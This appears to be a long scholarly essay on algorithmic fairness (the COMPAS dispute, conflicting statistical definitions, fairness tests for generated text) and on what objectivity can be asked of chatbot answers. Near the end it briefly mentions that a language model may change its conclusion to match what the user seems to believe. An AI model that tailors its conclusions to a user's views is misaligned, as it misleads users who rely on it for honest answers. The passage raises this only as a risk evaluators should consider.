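These proofs grew out of a public dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts use in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company behind it, denied this. COMPAS calculates its scores from 137 questions about matters such as earlier arrests, employment and housing, but not race.

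ProPublica compared error rates in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be labeled high risk. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely to be labeled low risk. Northpointe replied that ProPublica had used the wrong measure. By Northpointe's measure, predictive value, a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups.

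Chouldechova reanalyzed ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants and confirmed both findings. COMPAS was approximately calibrated, and its predictive value was about equal for the two groups at the cut-offs anyone proposed using. Its error rates were unequal at every cut-off, including the higher one that some critics of ProPublica preferred. In these records, 51 percent of the Black defendants and 39 percent of the white defendants reoffended. With those base rates, the equation shows that equal PPV and equal FNR would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual gap was wider because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white ones.

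Each side was therefore right by its own definition. Northpointe's figures help a judge decide how seriously to take a high-risk label, but they don't show that Black defendants who would not have reoffended were more likely than white ones to be labeled high-risk. In the worked example above, if every high-risk label added 12 months to a sentence, people who would never have reoffended would serve an average of 2.4 extra months in Group A and 0.6 in Group B.

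Criminal records explain some of the racial gap in the COMPAS data. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, number of earlier offenses and seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.72 times as high.

Both sides relied on the same records, and neither side's calculation could show whether those records were wrong. Courts know only about the crimes for which the police catch somebody, and according to FBI figures from the time, police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes. Some of the people counted as false positives may have reoffended without being caught. If the police catch offenders from one group more often than offenders from another, the base rates are also wrong, as is every fairness measure that depends on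 them.

### The same conflict in educational testing

Specialists in educational testing had reached a similar impasse 40 years earlier, as Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) describe in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*. After the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination in employment and publicly funded education, people began to ask whether admission and hiring tests broke the law.

T. Anne Cleary, who worked for a testing company, gave the first quantitative definition. Suppose a college uses one formula to predict every student's grades from their test scores. By Cleary's definition, the test is biased against a group if the predictions for its members are consistently too low, and biased in the group's favor if the predictions are consistently too high. Cleary compared scores on the SAT, an American college admission test, with grades at three colleges and found little evidence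 of bias. Later, larger studies found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned.

Robert Thorndike thought that fairness depended on how a college used the scores. Under Thorndike's definition, this ratio must be the same for each group:

(TP + FP) ÷ (TP + FN)

Thorndike's definition uses the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed. In the example of the two groups of 1,000, that ratio is 1 in both groups (500 ÷ 500 in Group A and 200 ÷ 200 in Group B). The program would therefore meet Thorndike's definition but not ProPublica's.

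In 1971 Richard Darlington showed how these definitions were related by rewriting them as correlations. Suppose the correlation between group membership and later success is 0.2, and the correlation between test score and success is 0.5. Each definition then gives a different answer to how strongly a fair test may correlate with group membership:

- Cleary's definition: 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4
- Thorndike's definition: 0.2
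- no direct effect of group on score once success is taken into account: 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1
- no correlation between group and score: 0

The four definitions generally require different correlations between test scores and group membership, and a test can have only one. Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's definitions agree only if the test predicts success perfectly or group membership is unrelated to success. These are essentially the two exceptions that Kleinberg and colleagues found in 2016. The correlation Thorndike's definition requires always falls between those required by Cleary's and the third definition, but Darlington doubted that this would make it popular, since "a compromise may end up satisfying nobody".

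In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed equal true positive rates, which amounts to equal false negative rates. In 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick examined the requirement that false positive and false negative rates both be equal, now known as equalized odds. They concluded that group parity was not workable and could lead to the discrimination it was meant to correct. They wanted colleges to put explicit values on the possible results of admitting or rejecting students, including the value of reducing disadvantage, and to choose the policy with the best expected result.

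Research on formal definitions then nearly stopped. In 2001, Cole wrote that it had produced no generally accepted way to determine whether a test is fair. The mathematics was sound, but a college couldn't use it to decide whether to care more about predicting grades or about how many places each group received. Robert Linn had already written in 1976 that "values are implicit in the models" and that people needed to discuss those values openly.

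A more modest method did last. Test makers began checking whether people of equal ability from different groups had the same chance of answering a particular question correctly. They usually estimated ability from the score on the whole test, which made the check practical but meant it could miss a bias that ran through every question.

### Hedden's coins

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, uses an imaginary case to argue that most of the formulas are not requirements of fairness, which would make the proofs matter less. Everyone receives a random coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to Room A or Room B. A program predicts how each coin will land, using the number on the label as the score and predicting heads if it is above 0.5.

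Room A has 12 people with coins labeled 0.75 and 8 with coins labeled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labeled 0.6 and 10 with coins labeled 0.4. If the coins land exactly as often as their labels suggest, each room gets 10 heads and 10 tails, so the base rates are equal. The error rates are not:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 3 ÷ 10 = 30% | 4 ÷ 10 = 40% |
| False negative rate | 1 ÷ 10 = 10% | 4 ÷ 10 = 40% |
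| Predictive value | 9 ÷ 12 = 75% | 6 ÷ 10 = 60% |
| Selection rate | 12 ÷ 20 = 60% | 10 ÷ 20 = 50% |

This program violates all of the eleven statistical definitions of fairness that Hedden checks except calibration within groups. But it is hard to see how it wrongs anyone because of their room, since it ignores the rooms and makes the best possible use of the labels. It makes more mistakes in Room B only because the coins there are harder to predict. Two groups of loan applicants could differ in the same way if one had mostly clear cases and the other mostly borderline ones.

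Hedden argues that unequal error rates do not in themselves make a prediction unfair. They may still be evidence of unfairness, and people can use a fair prediction unfairly. Hedden finds calibration more plausible as a requirement because, without it, the same score would mean different things for different groups.

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) reply in *People are not coins* that the coin example leaves out the feature that makes real predictions troubling. A coin's label describes that coin alone, whereas programs like COMPAS rely on what similar people did, because nobody can release a defendant a thousand times to see how often they reoffend. Viganò and colleagues think that this conflicts with a person's claim to be treated as an individual, and that equal error rates may therefore be required for such predictions even if they are not for coins.

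Other critics object that the rooms, which people enter at random, lack the histories that real groups have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes an argument by the philosopher Grant that living in a poor neighborhood statistically predicts both reoffending and failure to repay loans, but a resident who would repay has few ways to show it. Another critic, Hu, objects to calibration itself. A score may be calibrated for men and women and for Black and white people, but unless it is perfectly accurate, it can't be calibrated for every group those people belong to, so it doesn't mean the same thing for everyone.

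One counterexample is enough to show that fair predictions do not always require equal error rates, and Hedden's coin example seems to be one. Whether fair predictions about defendants require them is still an open question, and the answer depends on moral claims that Hedden designed the example to leave out.

### Hellman's defense of error rates

Hellman's *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) defends error rates with an argument that mostly withstands the coin example. Hellman argues that predictive value bears on what a judge should believe about a defendant, whereas fairness usually concerns what the judge does. The ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate is more relevant because it reflects a decision about which mistake is worse. A court that would rather free ten dangerous people than jail one harmless person should apply the same preference to everyone.

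But this ratio also depends on the base rate. In the example with 1,000 people in each group, it is 20 ÷ 20 = 1 in Group A and 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25 in Group B, although nobody chose to weigh the mistakes differently. Hellman accepts this and treats a difference in the ratio only as a reason to suspect unfairness. An investigator who finds such a difference should check whether the data are biased or whether the program is adding to an earlier injustice.

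Hellman's preferred remedy is to make the program more accurate, even if that requires using race. Unstable housing, for example, might predict reoffending among white defendants but not among Black defendants. A program without data on race would have to give housing the same weight for both groups. Many developers assume that American law forbids this use of race, but Hellman argues that the law is less restrictive than they think.

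In *Fairness in machine learning*, Long (2020) rejects equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Long holds that a fair decision-maker gives equal weight to the harm that mistakes cause each group. If the same bail burdens poorer defendants more, that may justify a different cut-off for them.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem proves only that certain quantities can't all be equal, though people sometimes cite it as proof that fair prediction is impossible. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, consider the conflicting definitions themselves problematic, so they don't see the conflict as a fundamental limit on fair prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues themselves don't recommend which definition to give up.

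The theorem also doesn't justify a gap of any particular size. If the program in the worked example improved to a PPV of 0.95 and an FNR of 0.05 in both groups, the false positive rate would fall from 20 to 5 percent in Group A and from 5 to 1.25 percent in the other group. Group A's rate would still be four times as high, but the difference would harm far fewer people. A company that attributes its program's unequal errors to the theorem should therefore also show that it could not have made the program more accurate.

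When two definitions conflict, slightly different versions of them may be compatible. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) describes a weaker form of calibration, called Spanning, that a program can satisfy together with equal error rates even outside the trivial cases. Anyone who uses Spanning would still have to argue that it is enough for their purpose.

The intended use often narrows the choice. If a high-risk label means jail, a false positive is a serious harm, so false positive rates deserve the most attention. If the same label gets a person help with housing and work, a false negative may be the greater harm because it withholds that help. An official who reads scores as probabilities needs them to be calibrated. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates suitable for hiring or admissions where the law calls for proportionate numbers, but hard to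 justify for predicting crime. In the worked example, even a program that made no errors would not meet this definition, because it would label 50 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other as high-risk.

Sometimes fairness means ignoring a real difference in risk. Airports screen everyone's bags although some passengers are more likely than others to carry a weapon, and many people would object if airports screened only the higher-risk passengers. In such cases, a more accurate prediction would not make the treatment fairer.

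A tester who chooses one definition can calculate the other group rates from the same four counts (true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives) and report them with almost no extra work. If the tester publishes these rates with the base rates, readers who prefer another definition can apply it to the same results.

### From predictions to open-ended text

If a company uses a language model to sort job applicants into "interview" and "reject", a tester can compare selection rates as with any other program. But when a model writes a bedtime story or explains a tax form, there is no correct label to compare with the output, so the tester can't count false positives.

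Anthis and colleagues go further and argue that no general-purpose language model can be fair across all its uses, even by a single demanding definition. One problem is that a model can't ignore group membership. A lender can delete the column that records an applicant's sex, although other columns may still reveal it, but ordinary text has no such column to delete. If a story mentions that Alice grew up in Portugal and so found a trip to South America easy, deleting "Portugal" also removes the clue that she went to Brazil and could speak the language.

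Whether a model should consider a trait such as sex also depends on the task. Ignoring sex might make a model fairer when it assesses a loan but could make it dangerous when it answers a medical question. A model with equal error rates in one city may have unequal rates in another with a different mix of people, and a chatbot's users live in thousands of cities. Developers also often connect several models, such as a chatbot that writes instructions for an image generator, and the combination may be unfair even if each model is fair on its own.

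Some definitions of fairness stop making sense when applied to a different kind of system. People might expect a fair search engine to give similar coffee shops similar exposure. But when somebody asks a chatbot how to roast coffee beans, it may answer from what it learned on several websites without sending visitors to any of them. The websites then get equal exposure because they all get none, so the definition is met even though their owners could reasonably complain.

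These arguments are persuasive against certifying a model as fair in general, but they are weaker than the word "impossibility" suggests. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they have not developed the arguments mathematically and that a new definition, made for general-purpose systems, might avoid these problems. Because language models follow instructions, a model might also learn to apply a different standard of fairness to each task, though it could have the same blind spots as the people who trained it. In the meantime, Anthis and colleagues recommend testing particular uses and ask developers to share information about what people actually use their models for.

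### Fair equality of chances

A tester who follows this advice still has to specify what fairness means for the chosen use. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement of (Un)fairness for Generative AI*, adapt for this purpose a principle called fair equality of chances, which Heidari and other researchers had earlier developed for programs that make predictions. Its formula is:

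F(b | s, d) = F(b | s′, d)

Here b is a benefit or harm, and F is its distribution, or how often people receive each amount of it. The features s and s′, such as two dialects, should make no difference, and d is whatever justifies different treatment. Among people with the same d, b should have the same distribution whichever dialect they use.

Some of the older definitions are special cases of the formula. Let b be a high-risk label, s a person's race, and d whatever justifies treating people differently. If d is whether the person reoffended, the formula requires equal false positive and false negative rates across races. If nothing justifies different treatment, d is empty and the formula requires equal selection rates. Much of the dispute over definitions can therefore be restated as a dispute about what belongs in d.

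Truong and colleagues apply the formula to three tests for stereotypes in generated text.

| Test | What it measures | Features it treats as arbitrary |
|---|---|---|
| Marked Personas | Words that set descriptions of a marginalized group apart from those of a dominant group | Gender, race |
| Counterfactual Sentiment Bias | How positive the text is when one detail of the prompt changes | Gender, country, occupation |
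| Psycholinguistic Norms | Emotional ratings of the words, from a list scored by psychologists | Gender, race, occupation, religion |

All three tests leave d empty, so they count any difference between groups as unfair, which is doubtful for occupation. Suppose a model writes about an exhausted janitor and a relaxed office worker. The janitor's gloomier story might express contempt for janitors or might reflect their longer hours and lower pay. A tester who thinks working conditions justify a difference in tone would move occupation into d and compare stories about male and female janitors instead.

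The tests also detect different harms. A program that rates how positive a text is may give a high score to patronizing praise, which Marked Personas might detect from words such as "exotic". The tests' scores are on different scales, and none of the tests specifies how large a difference must be to matter. Truong and colleagues think the threshold should depend on the use. A 1 percent rate of offensive replies might be tolerable in a general assistant but unacceptable in a program that supports people with mental illness.

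The formula doesn't determine which features belong in s and which in d, and some are hard to place. Giving paying subscribers better service seems reasonable, for example, but it may exclude people who can't afford to subscribe from something they need. Truong and colleagues want testers to consult the people affected and publish their assumptions. Two testers who disagree about the janitor would still reach different verdicts, but readers of their reports could trace the difference to whether each had put occupation in s or d.

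## Deciding what objectivity can be asked of a machine's answer

Suppose a city raises its minimum wage, and a user asks a chatbot whether the policy harmed workers. Good studies show that the increase raised the pay of 49,000 of the city's 50,000 low-paid workers by an average of $40 a week and caused the other 1,000 to lose their jobs, which had paid $500 a week. The chatbot answers, "Yes, the policy harmed workers. About 1,000 of them lost their jobs." The figure is right, but low-paid workers as a group now earn $1.46 million a week more, so another chatbot could cite equally correct figures and answer that the policy helped them.

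The complaint here is about what the answer asserts, not how the chatbot treats different groups, so the fairness formulas don't apply. A critic would probably say the answer isn't objective. Philosophers of science have studied objectivity for decades and found that the word covers several different demands.

*Objectivity Without Space*, a philosophical paper, separates two uses of the term. One concerns how to find things out and tell others, as when a reporter worries that a moral commitment to exposing war atrocities conflicts with the duty to write an objective report. The other concerns what exists, as when a microscopist worries about whether a structure seen in a cell is really there. If a policy eliminates 1,000 jobs, the loss is objective in the microscopist's sense, since the jobs are gone whatever anyone thinks of the policy. People who argue over whether a chatbot is objective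 are usually using the word in the reporter's sense.

### From the ideal specimen to the camera

The historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison traced the changing ideal of objectivity through scientific atlases, the picture books that show researchers what a plant, a skeleton or a crystal looks like. In the eighteenth century, atlas makers drew an ideal or typical specimen and left out the quirks of individual ones, which they believed was being true to nature. By the later nineteenth century, many scientists thought the artist's judgment was the problem and wanted a machine to make the record. The British physicist Arthur Worthington had spent years drawing the splashes of falling drops as symmetrical. When he photographed them in the 1890s, he saw that real splashes are uneven and that the perfect ones he had drawn never occurred. In the twentieth century, scientists again accepted a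 role for trained judgment, because an X-ray means little to someone who hasn't learned to read one.

People who trust a computer's result because no person intervened in it hold a nineteenth-century ideal that Daston and Galison call mechanical objectivity. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 40 percent of respondents believed that computer programs can make decisions free of human bias. A language model fits the ideal of mechanical objectivity poorly because it learns from people's writing and preferences, whereas a camera records light from its subject.

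The philosopher Thomas Nagel described a more demanding ideal in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). A person becomes more objective by stepping back and forming a picture of the world in which their own position is only one among many. Nagel also thought that this picture leaves things out, such as what an experience is like for the person who has it. A chatbot learned about minimum wages from people with salaries, employers and hometowns, so it may not be closer to this ideal than an economist is, even though it has none of these itself.

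### Eight ways to earn trust

In *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity*, Heather Douglas (2004) lists eight senses of objectivity, including only those that people can test in practice. She leaves out the view from nowhere because nobody can check whether knowledge is independent of all human knowers. Calling something objective in any of the eight senses means roughly "I trust this, and you should too", but each sense gives a different reason for the trust. Two concern people's dealings with the world, three concern an individual's reasoning, and three concern what a group does.

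| Sense | Reason for trust | Example for the wage answer |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulable | People can use the result to do other things reliably | Officials use the estimate to predict the effect of the next increase, and the prediction holds |
| Convergent | Independent methods give the same result | Payroll records and household surveys both show about 1,000 lost jobs |
| Detached | Nobody's wishes took the place of evidence | The figures stay the same whatever the user hopes to hear |
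| Value-free | No moral or political values entered the reasoning | Hard to meet for any answer that uses the word "harmed" |
| Value-neutral | The position is balanced across a range of values | The answer gives both the gains and the losses |
| Procedural | Anyone who follows the procedure gets the same result | Repeated runs give the same answer |
| Concordant | Competent observers agree without discussion | Economists who read the answer separately all accept it |
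| Interactive | The result has survived argument among varied critics | Employers, unions and economists have challenged it, and the developer has fixed the errors they found |

When people talk about faithfulness to the facts, they usually mean what the top two rows describe. These are signs that a result is reliable, and they come in degrees. Douglas is careful not to claim that they guarantee a true picture of the world.

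An answer can meet one of these standards and fail another. Douglas quotes the philosopher Arthur Fine, who wrote that "Bias and the impersonal are quite happy companions." A multiple-choice test gives the same score no matter who marks it, but the person who wrote the key decided what counted as correct. Likewise, a chatbot with its randomness switched off might give the same one-sided answer a thousand times.

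Convergence between methods is also easy to overrate, because it supports a result only if the methods could have gone wrong in different ways. If three chatbots agree about the minimum wage, they may have learned their answer from the same newspaper articles, in which case their agreement is little more evidence than one chatbot's answer.

People most often confuse the three senses of objectivity that concern individual reasoning. Detachment rules out believing a claim because one wants it to be true, and hardly anyone objects to that. Freedom from values rules out much more, including the judgment that one kind of mistake is worse than another. Douglas would no longer count it as worth wanting. Value neutrality permits values but requires a middle position among them. She thinks this suits legitimate disputes, such as one between protecting industrial jobs and preventing pollution, but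 not a dispute in which one side's values are racist.

Agreement among observers, like agreement among chatbots, can be misleading, because people with the same background may all miss the same thing. The philosopher Helen Longino therefore tied objectivity to criticism. She argued that a community's inquiry is more objective when the community has recognized places for criticism, shares standards for judging it, changes its views in response, and distributes intellectual authority equally. By this test, no answer is objective on its own. It matters whether outsiders can find out how a company's chatbot handles a question, raise objections, and get a correction or an explanation.

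### When the evidence is strong enough

Ordinary scientific work appears to need values even when the scientist is perfectly detached. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, set out the argument that philosophers now call the argument from inductive risk, the risk of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis:

1. Scientists, as part of their job, accept and reject hypotheses.
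2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain.
3. To accept one, a scientist must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be.
5. The seriousness of a mistake is an ethical matter, so scientists make ethical judgments as part of their job.

Rudner compared the claim that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison with the claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. People rightly demand more evidence for the claim about the drug. He thought this argument was stronger than the familiar observation that scientists choose their topics for personal or political reasons, because a critic can dismiss that choice as happening before the science starts.

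A chatbot that answers health questions faces the same decision, and a formula shows what the decision involves. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, F the cost of asserting it if it is false, and W the cost of withholding it if it is true. The expected cost of asserting the claim is (1 − p) × F, and the expected cost of withholding it is p × W. Asserting it is the better choice when:

p > F ÷ (F + W)

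Here are three cases with invented costs:

| Claim | F | W | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honey will soothe a healthy adult's cough | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Two medicines are safe to take together; the user lives near a pharmacist | 99 | 1 | 99% |
| The same two medicines; the nearest pharmacist is a day's journey away | 99 | 11 | 90% |

If the probability is 95 percent in every case, the chatbot should assert the claim about honey. It should withhold the claim about the medicines from the user near a pharmacist but assert it to the user who has nobody else to ask, even though the medical evidence is the same for both. A developer who uses one threshold for everything is still judging how bad each kind of error is. A uniform threshold of 95 percent implies that asserting a false claim is 19 times as bad as withholding a true one, for honey and for dangerous drugs alike.

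Language models have confidence thresholds for answering even when nobody sets them. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports an experiment in which Google's Gemma 27B could either answer a question or decline. At 38.6 percent confidence it was equally likely to do either, and above that level it usually answered. By the formula, a system would behave this way if a wrong answer were only 0.63 times as bad as a missed right one, whether or not Google intended that. When the researchers told the model which threshold to use, it adjusted only partly. An extra percentage point of confidence offset about two thirds of a point in the threshold.

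A threshold also works only as well as the probabilities behind it. If a chatbot makes 1,000 claims with 99 percent confidence, about 10 should be false. If such claims are right only 90 percent of the time, about 100 will be false, however carefully the threshold was chosen. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) warns that a model's stated confidence may be wrong in this way, and treats its thresholds as settings that worked in testing rather than as literal probabilities. A developer of a health chatbot would therefore need to check stated confidence against the actual error rate on health questions.

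### Giving the user a probability instead

Richard Jeffrey drew a different conclusion from Rudner's argument. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), he argued that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all, and should instead report how probable each one is. His example is the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A doctor who will inject a child needs more assurance than a vet who will inject a pet monkey, so a scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis once and for all cannot meet both their needs. If the scientist reports a probability, the doctor and the vet can each weigh the consequences of a mistake.

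This advice seems to suit chatbots, which rarely know who will use an answer or why. A chatbot could tell both users that the two medicines are about 95 percent likely to be safe together, and each could decide whether to visit a pharmacist first.

Rudner had anticipated the reply. A scientist who announces that the probability is 95 percent has accepted a hypothesis about the probability, and that hypothesis may also be wrong. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that hypothesis any more than they should accept others. He admitted that this left his view with serious, perhaps fatal, difficulties. He also noted that textbooks print the laws of electrodynamics without attaching a probability to them. Rudner's objection is weak when the error in a probability is small, since few decisions depend on whether a figure is 95 or 94 percent, but it is stronger when nobody can tell 95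 percent from 80.

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, found that by the time a scientist calculates a probability, other people have already made decisions that depend on the consequences of error. Her main example is a 1978 study in which Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years and then examined the females' livers for tumors. Regulators relied heavily on the results. Pathologists re-examined the liver slides for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980 and for the paper industry in 1990, and each of the three examinations produced different tumor counts. The seven pathologists in 1990 could not agree on how to classify the slides, so they voted and called any verdict with four votes a consensus.

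Classifying every doubtful slide as cancer makes dioxin look more dangerous and may burden industry with needless rules, while classifying every one as harmless risks exposing the public to a poison. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would normally help, but the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers, so they could tell which slides came from heavily dosed animals. With 50 rats at each dose, the study also could not have detected a dose that caused one extra cancer per hundred animals, so a finding of no effect did not show that the dose was safe.

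Douglas argues that values should not take the place of evidence, as they do when a pathologist sees a tumor because they would welcome a ban on dioxin. But a pathologist who has examined the slide honestly and is still unsure can properly consider which mistake would be worse. A chatbot that reports a probability of cancer from dioxin gives its user the result of all these judgments without showing the judgments themselves.

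Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, on the grounds that they have to communicate their results in particular forms. A hospital's chatbot may have a similar limit if it can reply only "safe", "unsafe" or "ask a doctor", since somebody has to decide which probabilities each reply covers.

### The case for keeping values out

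Many people still think that scientists should keep moral and political values out of their conclusions as far as they can, a view philosophers call the value-free ideal. In *Inductive risk*, Dressel (2022) states it as a goal to approach, so people can still hold it while accepting that nobody reaches it perfectly. Stamenkovic (2024), who resists philosophers' growing acceptance of values in science, discusses Gregor Betz, one of the ideal's main defenders.

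Betz first argues that if experts' values shape the findings a government acts on, a few experts are making decisions that belong to voters and their representatives. Personal choices raise the same problem. A patient acting on medical advice is not fully in charge if the advice already contains the doctor's view of which risks are worth taking. This objection is especially strong for a chatbot, since one company's view of acceptable risk may reach hundreds of millions of people.

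Betz then argues that scientists can avoid the judgments Rudner described by weakening their claims until almost no doubt remains. They can give a range instead of a single figure, show how the result changes under different assumptions, or say that the evidence is too thin for any estimate. "We cannot rule out that this dose causes cancer" may be as certain as "coal burns." The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarizes climate research for governments, has its authors match their claims to six levels of knowledge. They give a full probability distribution only at the highest level, and at the lowest they report that scientists understand the matter poorly. Betz argues that they can say this without weighing the consequences of being wrong, because it is hardly in doubt.

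This seems right for many questions, and it exposes a gap in the argument from inductive risk, which relies on the assumption that the scientist must say something bold enough to be wrong. But caution can also make an answer less useful. A chatbot can truthfully say of almost any medicine that nobody can rule out a rare harm, but that doesn't help a parent with a feverish child. Somebody has to decide how much usefulness to give up for certainty, and that decision depends on what users stand to lose. Betz's method doesn't remove this judgment, though it can make it smaller and more visible.

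Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, offers a way to use values without endorsing them. Advisers state the values as separate premises and work out several policies, each serving different goals. The chatbot could likewise let the user supply the aim, replying that the minimum wage increase succeeded if the aim was to raise low-paid workers' total earnings, and failed if the aim was to do so without anyone losing a job.

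Most specialists now reject the value-free ideal, although Brown (2024), in *For Values in Science*, cautions that the consensus is not complete. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) finds that support for the ideal appears to have declined since 2000. Rejecting the ideal does not by itself justify a chatbot in taking sides. Rudner and Douglas argue that someone must weigh the consequences of error, but neither argument shows that the developer's politics should decide what a chatbot concludes.

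### Values inside the program

The developer makes similar choices when building the program. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* (2024), Gabbrielle Johnson, whose account of bias came up earlier, applies the philosophers' arguments to software that learns from data. Johnson argues that such software can never work from "just the facts" because it always has to go beyond its data.

What can be asked of a machine's answer also depends on how much harm its errors would do. Johnson imagines a program that recognizes human shapes. If it switches on office lights, people can put up with 75 percent accuracy. If it stops a self-driving car from hitting pedestrians, the designers should demand near-perfect accuracy. Johnson sees the COMPAS dispute in the same way, and takes those who gave most weight to equal false positive rates to have been arguing about which mistakes do the most damage.

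Johnson also denies that designers can stay neutral by considering only scientific virtues such as simplicity. American regulators approved the sleeping pill Ambien in 1992 with one recommended dose for everyone, which was simpler than separate doses by sex. But the trials had not accounted for average differences in how men and women process the drug. About twenty years later, researchers found that doctors had been prescribing women nearly twice the proper amount, and that many women still had enough in their blood the next morning to impair their driving. In Johnson's view, the preference for simplicity had incorporated an older habit of treating men as the standard case.

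Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in Machine Learning*, thinks part of this argument is too hasty. Designers often choose an assumption because it makes the program more accurate. The engineers who built an early program for reading handwritten digits in 1989 assumed that a feature worth detecting in one part of an image is probably worth detecting in another. That assumption reflects how shapes work and has no obvious political content. But the engineers also chose their measure of error partly because it made the calculation manageable. Sterkenburg accepts that such choices always involve more than the pursuit of truth, and objects only to the idea that the pursuit of truth therefore explains nothing about them.

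The disagreement affects how an evaluator examines a program. On Sterkenburg's view, the evaluator can ask why the developer made each choice and concentrate on those that evidence about accuracy did not settle. If every choice were equally a matter of values, the evaluator would have no reason to examine one before another. The same goes for research into how a model works inside. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that the right level of detail depends on the purpose, since someone who only wants to monitor or steer a model may need a less exact explanation than someone with other aims.

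### Words that describe and judge at once

The values in the wage answer are visible in the word "harmed". In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), the philosopher Bernard Williams called words such as "cruel", "brave" and "treacherous" thick concepts. They both describe an action and judge it, whereas thin words such as "good" and "wrong" judge it but describe very little. "Harm" is fairly thick, since a person who says that a policy harmed workers reports a change in the workers' lives and counts it against the policy.

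It often helps to remove the judgment by replacing "harmed workers" with "eliminated 1,000 jobs", but the new sentence doesn't answer the user's question, and an editor still has to decide which changes to report. Williams also doubted that people can always find a neutral description that covers the same cases as a thick word such as "cruel". To know whether a new case counts as cruel, a person has to understand why people object to cruelty.

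Anna Alexandrova, a philosopher who works on the science of well-being, calls claims of this type mixed claims. A mixed claim is an empirical claim about a cause or a correlation in which at least one term depends on a value judgment. "Long commutes reduce well-being" is an example, because researchers can't measure well-being until they have decided what makes a life go well. Alexandrova wants scientists to keep making such claims, since they are often the reason for the research, but she worries that researchers will impose their own values on the public or fail to notice that they have used any.

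She proposes that researchers find the value judgments in their measures and make them explicit, check whether the conclusion holds under the different judgments that reasonable people make, and consult the people affected if it doesn't. The wage figures pass the check under some definitions of harm and not others:

| Meaning of "harmed workers" | Result | Harmed? |
|---|---|---|
| Low-paid workers' total earnings fell | They rose by $1.46 million a week | No |
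| More workers lost than gained | 1,000 lost and 49,000 gained | No |
| Some workers suffered a serious loss | 1,000 lost their jobs | Yes |

The bare answer "Yes" is therefore not objective by Alexandrova's standard, because it hides a choice that determines the result. But a thick word does not always make an answer partisan. If the policy had cut the pay of all 50,000 workers and helped nobody, the answer would be "Yes" in every row, and a chatbot could say so without taking sides between the definitions.

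### Whose position, and which risks

Consulting the people affected can also give a more accurate picture of the facts. Standpoint theory, which grew out of feminist philosophy, holds that people with little power often notice things that those in charge overlook. A restaurant worker may know that the owner now expects an unpaid half hour of cleaning after each shift, which payroll records would not show. The philosopher Sandra Harding argued that researchers who ignore their own social position achieve only weak objectivity, because they don't examine the assumptions they share. Her strong objectivity requires them to "investigate the relation between subject and object". She advised starting research from the lives of marginalized people, though she did not claim that those people are always right.

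*From Bias to Positionality* (2026) applies this tradition to language models. It proposes describing a model's position, meaning the stance that results from its data, built-in values, safety rules and other features of its production, instead of asking whether the model is unbiased. The proposal does not treat a model as a person with experiences of its own. Users could learn from such a description, for instance, that most of what a model learned about wages came from English-language news, but they would still need to check whether 1,000 people lost their jobs. People also disagree about whose lives research should start from. The owner of a small shop that closed after the wage increase might say the economists had overlooked shopkeepers.

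Inkeri Koskinen offers an account of objectivity that doesn't rank standpoints. To call something objective, on this account, is to say that people have effectively averted the important epistemic risks, which are the risks of error that come from their own imperfections as knowers. This explains why Douglas found so many senses of the word. Detachment guards against wishful thinking, a fixed procedure guards against personal quirks, and criticism from varied people guards against blind spots that a group shares. The list can also include Harding's advice, which guards against a blind spot of the powerful.

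Koskinen was writing about human failings, and a language model has others. It may invent a source, or change its conclusion to match what the user seems to believe. Safeguards designed for scientists could miss both. An evaluator who applies Koskinen's account to chatbots would therefore need to list the ways chatbots go wrong and decide which of those risks are important. That decision depends on how serious the resulting errors would be, in line with Rudner's argument.

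### The text, the process and the evaluator

Douglas warns against confusing a process with its product. She thinks that, strictly speaking, objectivity belongs to the result, which people call objective because of how someone arrived at it. When a company promises an objective chatbot, or a US government rule calls for a truth-seeking one, the promise or rule could apply to the text of the answers, the process that produces them or the people who judge them. The wage answer can do well in one of these respects and badly in another.

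| | What to check | Senses that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Whether independent sources support the 1,000 lost jobs; whether the answer mentions the 49,000 raises; whether it defines "harmed" | Convergent, value-neutral |
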